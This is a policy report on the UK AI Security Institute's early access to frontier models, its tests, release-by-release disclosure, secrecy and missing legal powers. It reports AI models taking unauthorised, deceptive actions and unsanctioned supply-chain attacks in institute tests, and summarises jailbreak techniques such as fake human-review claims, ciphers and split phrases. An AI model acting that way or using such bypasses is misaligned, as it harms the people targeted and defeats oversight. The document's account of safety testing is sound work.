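The best-documented early tests are two that the British and American institutes ran together in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model that Anthropic released on 22 October. The institutes ran separate tests of its safeguards and its skills in biology, hacking and software development. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a summary four weeks after it. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that this was the first time the institutes had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

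The British team gave the model 47 hacking challenges. The team had developed 32 of them privately, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. The model solved 36% of the "apprentice" level challenges, against 29% for the best older model. It scored 47% against 35% on general reasoning tasks and was about level on software engineering. The gains were modest, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The British team did not publish its biology results.

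Jailbreaks also routinely defeated Claude's safeguards in this exercise. NIST does not report any change that Anthropic made in response before the launch. It stressed that users could jailbreak other companies' models too, so the result was not a reason to single out Anthropic.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the second joint test, of a model OpenAI released on 5 December. The version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but cautioned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

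o1 did better than older models on the American team's hacking tests but worse on the British team's. It solved 45% of the 40 public challenges in the American set, compared with 35% for the best older model. On the British apprentice-level tasks it solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best older model. It also did worse on the British software engineering tasks, scoring 50% against 67%. The two teams used different tasks, which may explain the gap, but the tool problems may also have hidden some of what o1 could do. So even when a company gives early access in good faith, the test results can be a poor guide to the model it will sell.

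NIST describes both periods of access as "limited" and does not give their length in days. It acknowledges that more time and resources could have widened the findings.

### What early testing changed in 2025

In 2025 the institute began months-long work with OpenAI and Anthropic on their safeguards, and both companies described the results on 12 September. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including to unpublished tools and safeguard details. These two programmes are the best public evidence that early access can change a product.

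The OpenAI programme concerned biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began attacking the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and GPT-5 in May. ChatGPT agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August, so the institute had about two months before the first launch and three before the second, though OpenAI does not say when the institute received each version of the models.

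OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. It also gave them its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the monitoring models that check conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately, and disabled the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The teams met about once a week. When the institute broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the institute tried again.

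The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work across many harmful requests, and OpenAI used these to train and measure its monitors. Others described faults in the product's configuration that let users enter or extract harmful material without triggering any check, and OpenAI fixed them. By the end, the institute's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings while developing it. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

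CEPA's article says the flaws would have let users develop biological weapons and that OpenAI fixed them all before release, but OpenAI claimed less. It wrote that "some" reports led to particular kinds of fix, gave no dates for the fixes, and described the work as continuing beyond any single launch. It also said the testers had help that real attackers would lack, so some flaws would have been hard to find from outside. The work went through rounds of attack and repair from May, so OpenAI very probably made some of the fixes before August, but its account does not show how many.

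Anthropic's programme covered its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that try to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says both institutes tested several versions of the filters before deployment on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers had models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, a list of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters gave each message. They could use the scores to see how close a failed attack had come and adjust the next one.

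The testers found that a message falsely claiming a human had already reviewed it could get past the filter entirely, and Anthropic patched this. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations in a form the filters did not recognise. Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Other attacks used ciphers or broke a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection of both.

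Anthropic says the testers found weaknesses "both before and after deployment" but does not say when each was found or which country's testers found it. Its account shows that government testing led to changes and that some testing took place before release, but not that the British pre-release tests led to the largest changes.

The American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to ChatGPT agent and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that, combined with a trick to hijack the agent, let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company that hosts its own model can make such fixes quickly, but users are exposed until someone finds the flaws.

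Narayan said in December 2025 that the institute worked with developers to find weaknesses and "fix them before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This is a fair description of the programmes, but a looser claim than fixing weaknesses before release. Safeguards had improved by then, with expert testers needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes for earlier models. AISI still reported weaknesses in every system it had tested. The institute's work probably contributed to the improvement, but the companies also did a great deal of testing themselves.

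### Testing in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. CEPA reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States allowed to judge the model's safety. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed at a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

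The institute then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The first round, which the institute had described as "pre-deployment testing", had therefore underestimated what the same model could do within weeks. If a company promised only one test before launch, the institute would miss that kind of change unless the company also shared later versions, as Anthropic did here.

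OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the institute had access to a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer hacking requests. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack once in ten attempts.

The institute also attacked the model's safeguards against use for hacking, and an expert took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes, almost certainly by the day of the release, since it described them in a card with that date. This makes GPT-5.5 the clearest case of a fix before release. But OpenAI misconfigured the version it sent back, so the institute could not check whether the changes worked, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

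OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns, in which outside testers found that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. This is reassuring about those attacks, but it does not show whether the institute's six-hour attack still worked. A few more days of access might have answered that, if the launch date had allowed them.

The director's letter to MPs confirms an early test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, AISI published results showing that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. According to The Next Web, the testers had used a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. OpenAI says it checks Astra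 against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, so findings from one model can help protect the next.

### Release by release

The table covers the main releases for which there is evidence of whether the institute tested the model beforehand, and some important ones for which this is not known. The release date is the first day anyone outside the company could use the model, even if only a restricted group could. "Not known" means no public source settles the question.

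| Released | Developer | Model | Early access for the institute | Who confirms it | Length and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google | Gemini Ultra | Reported | Unnamed sources, to TIME | Not known |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 | Reported not | Politico | None |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | Apparently not | Press reports | None |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | The institute, to MLex | Near-final version; length not known |
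| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | NIST; Anthropic | "Limited period"; skills and safeguards |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | Yes | NIST | "Limited period"; version with tool faults |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Google, to TIME | Access after release |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Anthropic | Unprotected versions, safeguard prototypes; length not known |
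| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Yes | OpenAI | Work began in May; fewer guardrails, safeguard prototypes |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | Anthropic | As for Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Yes | OpenAI | As for ChatGPT agent |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Google | Not known |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | AISI | "Pre-release snapshot"; length not known |
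| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | AISI | Newer version followed; length not known |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Yes | OpenAI | Launch version and one with fewer refusals; length not known |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Minister, to the Lords | Not known |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | The institute's director | None |
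| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The institute's director | Hacking filters off; length not known |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic; OpenAI | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Not known | Nobody | Not known |
| By 12 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Before wide release; not known for first users | Narayan | Not known |
| 2024–2026 | Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI | All models | Not known | Nobody, for any named model | Not known |
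| 2026 | Chinese developers | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not known | Nobody | AISI has tested all three |

Access seems to have become deeper after 2024. In that year's joint tests, the institute had a limited period with a model that was nearly ready. The following year it had prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic were still building. The tests also began to cover more than criminal misuse. The institute used its early copy of Opus 4.5 to look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the people responsible for the model intend.

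Google's record is less consistent. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro, nearly eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said it had given early access to bodies including the institute. That suggests the omission in March 2025 was a lapse or a choice about one release, rather than a policy of refusing access. But Google has disclosed much less than OpenAI or Anthropic about what the institute received, and no public account describes the institute finding a flaw in a Gemini model that Google then fixed.

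The table does not show what share of frontier releases the institute tested early. The institute has also tested other models without making clear when. For example, its April 2026 post comparing models on the company attack includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, but the institute did not say there whether it first tested them before or after release. Ministers have refused to list the models under test, so such gaps remain.

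### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Between February 2024 and October 2026, the institute did not name a model from Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Mistral in the title or summary of any blog post. This does not show that those companies refused access, because the institute does not publish every test and may never have asked them.

In a House of Commons exchange on 20 May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said the institute's "pre-release analysis" had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her wording implies that the institute had analysed Grok before release. Narayan neither confirmed nor corrected this, and replied that many of the images were already illegal. The institute concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so even a thorough pre-release test might not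 have covered Grok's image tools.

Later in the same exchange Narayan said the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models". If "engaged" means tested, the statement is not true of every model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. If it means the institute had been in contact with each company at some point before a launch, the statement could be true even if some companies never shared a model. He did not define "frontier companies", so it is unclear whether he meant to include Meta or xAI.

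The institute has tested several Chinese models, but it may not have needed the developers' cooperation. In July 2026 it published a preliminary assessment, carried out with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking skills. It also tested the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lack of confirmed early access matters more for open models, because their developers cannot recall them.

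### What the companies' agreements say about access

OpenAI describes its arrangement with the institute as a voluntary agreement. Anthropic also refers to an agreement, under which the institute tested its classifiers, and lists the institute among its outside evaluators on the page where it tracks its voluntary commitments. In their accounts of September 2025, both companies gave far more detail than any minister had about what they had shared. The accounts do not state what the companies were obliged to share, how long before a launch the institute must receive a model, whether the duty covers every model, or what happens if a company's own government objects.

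In December 2025 the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, which it described as a research agreement. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced on 5 May 2026, covers evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards, and researching how society can cope with AI. The evaluations and safeguard tests could take place before release, but the institute's short description does not mention timing.

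CEPA's article says the institute has "reached agreements" with all four companies, "who have shared access to their frontier models for evaluation before deployment". The second part describes what the companies have done, which is not necessarily what the agreements require. The article is the only public source for early access to a Microsoft model, and it does not name the model. Its author was a Google policy fellow at CEPA, which is a reason for some caution about her praise of the arrangement.

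The British and American governments' agreement of April 2024 is more explicit about access. The institute's summary says the two sides agreed to "share model access". In August 2024, when NIST announced its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it said it planned to work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies. In principle, then, Britain might get access to an American model through the American institute, without its own agreement with the developer. This depends on Washington's willingness, so it would have helped little in September 2026.

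OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that continuous collaboration finds more than a single test before launch, and the results of 2025 support them. Testers who had worked on several versions of a safeguard could find flaws that a newcomer with a week's access would probably miss. But when testing is not tied to a launch, it is harder to show that a company has missed a deadline. Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from the institute while the company's staff were still in daily contact with the testers about other models.

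## Why can outsiders not tell which models were withheld?

Only the institute's staff and the developer's staff are sure to know whether the institute tested a model before release. A developer has little reason to announce that it withheld a model, and ministers mostly decline to discuss individual models, though MPs have been asking since April 2024. The only official confirmation so far that a company withheld a named model appears to be the institute's letter about Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed a Financial Times report.

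### What the committee asked for

On 17 April 2024, two days before Politico reported on the companies' failure to share models, MPs asked Michelle Donelan in the Commons which models the institute would test before release. She did not confirm any. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 28 May 2024, records the exchange.

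The committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, describe the tests and summarise the findings. It also asked whether developers had made any changes as a result, and whether any had declined changes the institute requested. Finally, it asked which models the institute had been unable to access, and why. If a developer had refused access, the government "should name them and detail their justification for doing so".

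Answers to these questions would have distinguished cases that the press reports treated as the same. The institute may have missed a model because it never asked for access, the two sides could not agree terms in time, or the company refused.

The committee cited Politico for the claim that only Google DeepMind had given early access. It referred to a "reported agreement" at Bletchley and added "if true" to its warning that a lack of access would undermine the institute's mission. Although its members had questioned Clifford and Donelan in person, they relied on a news article for which companies had given access.

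The press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, lacks that caution and presents the agreement as a fact. In it the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models, although the Bletchley testing statement contains no such promise. He also wanted the government to name any developers "who do not submit their models", which goes further than the report because it would include a company that the institute had never approached.

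Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that DSIT did not respond when the magazine asked whether the department had tested all the models that companies had agreed to share. The approaching election may explain this, since departments say little during a campaign.

### What the government answered

The new Labour government's reply came out on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published it as a special report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

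According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, the government replied that the institute was working with several developers but that many details "are commercially sensitive and cannot be published". *Governance of AI*, a summary by another law firm, Wiggin, adds that work continued on "securing access agreements with frontier AI developers for both pre- and post-deployment testing". Both quotations are the lawyers' wording of the government's position. Neither firm mentions a list of models or a company that had refused, and lawyers writing for clients who follow AI regulation would probably have reported a named refusal.

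| What the committee asked for | The reply, as the two law firms summarise it | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested before release | Work with several developers; many details too sensitive to publish | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgraded version and o1; Gemini Ultra, from press reports |
| The nature of the tests | Not covered separately | Outlines for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
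| A summary of the findings | Not covered separately | Scores for the same two models, without the British biology results for Claude |
| Changes that developers made | Not covered | No examples in the accounts of the two joint tests |
| Changes that developers declined to make | Not covered | Nothing |
| Models the institute could not get, and why | Still working on access agreements | Press reports, mainly Politico's |
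| Developers that refused, and their justification | No names | Comments to Politico from Anthropic's Jack Clark and a Meta spokesperson |

The reply's remark about access agreements shows that, fourteen months after DSIT had told the Commons of companies' commitments to early testing, the government was still trying to secure agreements with at least some of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all shared models by then, so the missing agreements may have been with Meta or other companies, or the government may have been seeking firmer terms from the first three. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic "and others", without naming the others.

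### The running commentary

MPs then tried written questions. In one, dated 2 January 2026, an MP cited the public fact that Google had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether the institute had received "equivalent pre-deployment access" to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered on 14 January. According to Hansard, he said the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it was testing or had access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

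The question was about models that were already out and needed only a yes or no for each company, whereas a running commentary would report on tests as they happen. For OpenAI and Anthropic, part of the answer was already public, because four months earlier both had described the institute's work on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The refusal therefore mattered most for xAI and Meta, since nobody has confirmed that either gave the institute early access to any named model.

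Two more questions concerned xAI's chatbot, Grok. In the first, reproduced from the official record in Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026), an MP asked whether the institute had assessed Grok for harms before its launch. Narayan replied on 10 February that the institute regularly tests models "across leading labs" and works with them to improve safeguards, but he would not discuss which models. The second question was what information the department held on the institute's assessment of Grok, a wording that assumed there had been one. In his answer of 5 March, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan neither accepted nor corrected that assumption.

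Ministers have said more about cases where the institute did get access. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters in April 2026 that the institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos had attracted interest from other countries. In May, according to Hansard, an MP asked about engagement with Anthropic, and Narayan told the Commons that the institute had engaged with the company before it deployed Mythos. Another written answer that year, also in Hansard, said the institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", without giving an example. It also said the institute had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

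Ministers sometimes confirm that the institute had access to a model, but almost never confirm that it didn't. Their silence about a model doesn't mean that the developer withheld it, because they also say nothing about many models that the institute probably tested.

On 4 September 2026, three days after the release of Mythos 5.1, Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly before deployment, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. She did not repeat the committee's 2024 request for the names of developers that had refused.

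Onwurah also objected to Matt Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public research funder, because of the conflict of interest at ARIA. But Clifford had also given MPs their fullest account of the 2023 access negotiations, and had described negotiating with Anthropic, among other companies.

### Is secrecy justified?

Developers have a strong commercial reason for secrecy before a launch. Rivals would like to know that a model exists, what it can do, and when the testers received it. If the institute leaked any of this, every developer would have a reason to stop sharing. *Recent UK developments on AI regulations and governance*, an overview by the law firm Wright Hassall, describes an institute that has to balance fierce competition over releases against its part in the public discussion of AI.

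Most of that sensitivity ends when the model is released. According to the dates on its website, the institute published its report on o1 on 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed how testers had beaten their safeguards, which revealed far more than a list of model names would. Some secrets last longer, such as an abandoned prototype or the details of a filter still in use, but a list of released models need not include them.

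Security is a good reason to withhold findings, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen could itself be dangerous. Information that makes AI safer can also be hard to separate from information that would help a competitor or a hostile state build a more capable system. The British team published its hacking scores for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not its biology results, which suggests a way to deal with this.

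The fact that a test took place is much less sensitive than its results. A full list of tests might show criminals which models no government had examined, where they could expect weaker safeguards. But criminals can already try the models themselves, and publishing the list some months late would give developers time to arrange a test after release.

The strongest objection to naming companies is that the institute needs their goodwill. According to Hansard, a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that developers respect the institute, and "That is why it has early access". If the government shamed a company that had shared nine models for withholding a tenth, the company might stop sharing models altogether, and the institute could not compel it to continue. It can also be unclear who refused. If a company offers three days of access and the institute insists on three weeks, each can claim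 that the other rejected a reasonable offer.

The institute risked this goodwill in early August 2026, when it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the models behind the unauthorised actions in its July tests. The Indian Express quotes Narayan commenting on the "deliberate, deceptive actions" of the two models. OpenAI kept sharing models, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than a month later. Washington was probably the reason, though the publicity may have contributed.

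In September 2026 the government also had to consider its ally, the United States. A minister who listed the models withheld at the White House's request would have been criticising the American administration while asking it to change its mind. The Indian Express reports that Narayan spoke in October of a long-standing relationship with the United States built on trust. Protecting that relationship is a good reason to stay quiet for a few weeks, but it does not justify permanent secrecy.

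Ministers may also have been protecting themselves. Donelan had told MPs in 2023 that the companies had signed up to a landmark agreement, and a list of refusals a few months later would have embarrassed her government. No document shows that this influenced what ministers disclosed, and the Labour ministers who took over had less reason to protect her claim.

### What secrecy costs

A company loses nothing by refusing access if nobody learns of the refusal. Two cases suggest that publicity makes a difference. Google announced early access for the institute to Gemini 3 Pro within three months of the parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the White House reportedly dropped its request 17 days after Politico revealed it. However, Google may have planned to share Gemini 3 Pro anyway, and British lobbying, rather than the headlines, may have persuaded the White House.

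Secrecy also makes errors hard to correct. The insiders who reportedly thought Politico's 2024 article "very wrong" did not feel free to explain why. If they were right, the committee based its recommendation partly on a mistake that the government could have corrected. Otherwise, the companies Politico named escaped some of the criticism they deserved.

This secrecy can also harm the institute. Before Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's analysis had not stopped Grok's sexualised images, Narayan had twice declined to say whether it had assessed Grok. Dodds may have been blaming it for a test that never took place, or she may have been entitled to ask what the testers had missed. Narayan could not say which without abandoning his policy.

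Parliament also needs to know how often companies failed to give access, so that MPs can judge whether the voluntary system is working. The committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments "prove insufficient". Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, had told the committee that relying solely on companies' own tests gave the department "some pause for thought". MPs similarly have to rely on the government's own account of its access to models.

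### What could be published safely

The institute's founding paper, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world". The government has since published a report on what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do", and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency as a reason for publishing it. A report on capabilities does not answer the committee's questions about which companies had cooperated.

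Publishing a list some months after each release could address most of them. For every frontier model, the list would give the date when people outside the company could first use it, whether the institute had it before then, and for how many days. If the institute had no early access, the list would show whether it had asked, and whether the obstacle was a disagreement over terms, a refusal by the developer or a request from another government. The developer could add its own explanation, which would provide the justification the committee wanted and make it harder for the government to present a dispute unfairly. The list would omit sensitive findings.

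The delay should be long enough for the two sides to settle their terms or finish a late test, but short enough that people are still using the model. Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5.1 by 25 November 2026, less than three months after releasing it. With a six-month delay, the entry would have appeared after most users had moved on, so three months looks more sensible.

Such a list would expose the institute as well as the companies, because it would show if the institute had never asked xAI or Meta for a model. That might be uncomfortable for the institute, but it would not harm security.

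If naming companies is too risky, the government could publish yearly totals. Ministers already give the number of models tested, and they could add how many the institute had requested, received before release, received afterwards and never received. These figures would show whether voluntary access was improving, though not which companies had refused. They could go in the quarterly reviews of AI regulation that the committee had asked for. Ministers could also give the names to a select committee in private. MPs would then know whether a press report was wrong, even if they could not explain why in public.

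Developers can disclose whether the institute tested their models without waiting for the government. At Seoul they agreed to explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing their models, and OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 describes which versions the institute received. Meta and xAI could also say whether the institute tested their models. The institute could ask for a clause in each access agreement that lets either side confirm, after launch, whether a test took place. Some agreements may already include one, but outsiders cannot check because the terms are unpublished.

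## What could the UK do when a company said no?

The UK could negotiate, offer help, complain, or ask the company's own government to intervene. It had no legal power to demand the model, delay its release or fine the company. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists this lack of power among ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. Labour promised binding rules before it won the 2024 election, but more than two years later ministers had not introduced a bill.

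### Why the promises were hard to enforce

British law mostly regulates AI when someone uses it, through existing bodies such as Ofcom, the communications regulator. In May 2026, according to Hansard, an MP asked about moving beyond non-binding agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, pointed to those rules and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Such rules apply only once a product reaches people in Britain, and no law requires a developer to show anyone an unreleased model. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that the Bletchley deal was non-binding. The access contracts that followed may bind the companies more tightly, but their terms are secret.

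A company that refused also faced no penalty. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, as a minister told the Lords in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026), but no similar fine exists for withholding a model from the institute. At worst, a company could expect criticism, and it often avoided even that because ministers rarely disclosed refusals.

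A company could agree to give access and still provide very little, such as two days instead of two months, because the two sides never published a minimum length or depth of access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 before the institute could check the repaired safeguards, it broke no published term.

It is just as unclear what the company has to share. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that any legal requirement would have to settle whether testers get only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. Testers who only typed questions into a chat window would not have seen the unauthorised actions in the institute's July tests, which came from agents with internet access and with the developers' hacking filters switched off.

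Companies also had a commercial reason to release quickly, as Clifford had predicted. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, former employees told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in 2026 about this pressure, and about contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. The companies rejected the charge. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, the OpenAI executive Tom Duff Gordon cites the company's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough".

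OpenAI's decision to scrap a flagship model is good evidence that it will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But it based that decision on its own findings and its own standard. The committee heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The harder case for a voluntary system is when a company's staff are satisfied with a model but the institute wants another week of testing.

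The last difficulty is that most of these companies answer first to another government. The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That slightly overstates the limit, since Britain can regulate what a foreign company sells to British customers, as Ofcom does. It has much less power over a model that the company is still building in California or sells only to Americans. When the US and UK governments wanted different things in September 2026, the companies had more to lose by displeasing the US government.

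### An illustration: what a week is worth

These causes reinforce one another, and a simple calculation shows how. **The figures below are invented for illustration and do not describe any real company.**

Suppose that testing by the institute would delay a launch by a week, costing the company £20 million, and that the company would lose £50 million in contracts and goodwill if the public learned it had skipped the test. The company would then gain by skipping the test if the chance of exposure were below 40% (£20 million divided by £50 million). If the government could also impose a fine, the expected loss from skipping would rise by the chance of the fine multiplied by its size.

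| Situation | Expected cost of exposure | Expected fine | Total | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals usually stay secret (10% chance of exposure) | £5m | None | £5m | Skipping the test |
| The government publishes every refusal (100%) | £50m | None | £50m | Waiting |
| Exposure at 10%, plus a 50% chance of a confidential £18m fine | £5m | £9m | £14m | Skipping the test |
| The same fine, announced publicly (exposure rises to 50%) | £25m | £9m | £34m | Waiting |
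| Exposure at 10%, plus a 50% chance of a £500m fine, which is 10% of a £5bn revenue | £5m | £250m | £255m | Waiting |

In this example, if refusals stay secret, the company gains £20 million by skipping the test, at an expected cost of £5 million. If publicity is certain, it waits and gains nothing, so the government's silence is worth £15 million to the company. A modest fine changes the company's decision only if the regulator announces the fine. If releasing a week earlier is worth £200 million instead, only the large fine makes the company wait, even if publicity is certain.

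The most doubtful assumption is that early access delays the release. If the institute can test while the company finishes its own checks, there may be no delay, and refusing would gain the company nothing. The institute's findings are also useful to the company. But the calculation leaves out the harm that an untested model could do to other people. The company bears only part of that harm, so a choice that benefits the company can still be bad for the public.

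### What leverage the UK did have

The institute's expertise gave companies a reason to cooperate voluntarily. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April 2026. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. They also note that safety institutes and independent evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use Inspect, its free testing software. A developer that shares a model with the institute therefore has skilled people try to break it at public expense, and receives an assessment that customers may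 trust more than the developer's own.

This advantage lasts only while such testers are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn of growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. In 2025 Google named three private testers alongside the institute, and a developer that wants an outside opinion by a certain date can buy one.

The government also knows things about security threats that companies do not. According to the UK government, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which deals with attacks on British networks. That makes the institute's advice on hacking more valuable than a contractor's. But its testers could not put classified material into a model running on a company's servers. American companies can also get similar advice from US agencies, and the White House wanted those agencies to see the models first.

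Public contracts may be the government's strongest unused means of pressure. Ministers could refuse to buy any model that the institute had not tested before release, but there is no sign that they made this a condition. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could help write the testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, which would be a step towards such a condition. Parliament was also considering a related power in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the peer Lord Holmes describes government amendments that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. The amendments target high-risk suppliers, so using them against a developer that withheld a model would take a further decision.

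A boycott would also hurt the government. Narayan said two government pilots had used frontier AI to help identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, according to The Tribune. If ministers stopped buying from the developer with the best model for this work, attackers might have better tools than the people defending British public services. British public contracts may also matter little to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

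Some regulators have powers over products on sale in Britain, and the institute's findings can reach them. A government witness told a committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. Ofcom could act on what it learned if a chatbot within its remit broke the Online Safety Act. This route works only after release and only for harms the Act covers, so it could not help the institute obtain a model.

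Google's concern for its reputation gave Britain some leverage over the company after the parliamentarians' letter of 2025, and MPs continued to use reputational pressure. In autumn 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Executives have to answer such questions in public, but MPs can only ask about refusals they know of.

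A believable threat of legislation would also have given the UK leverage, because a company that preferred voluntary testing would have had a reason to make it work. That threat weakened with each year that passed without a bill.

Diplomacy worked best in the one case where another government was the obstacle. Narayan lobbied Washington, and access returned after 17 days. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still relying on persuasion. His office reports that he had pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks, asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible", and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation.

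### What happened to the promised law

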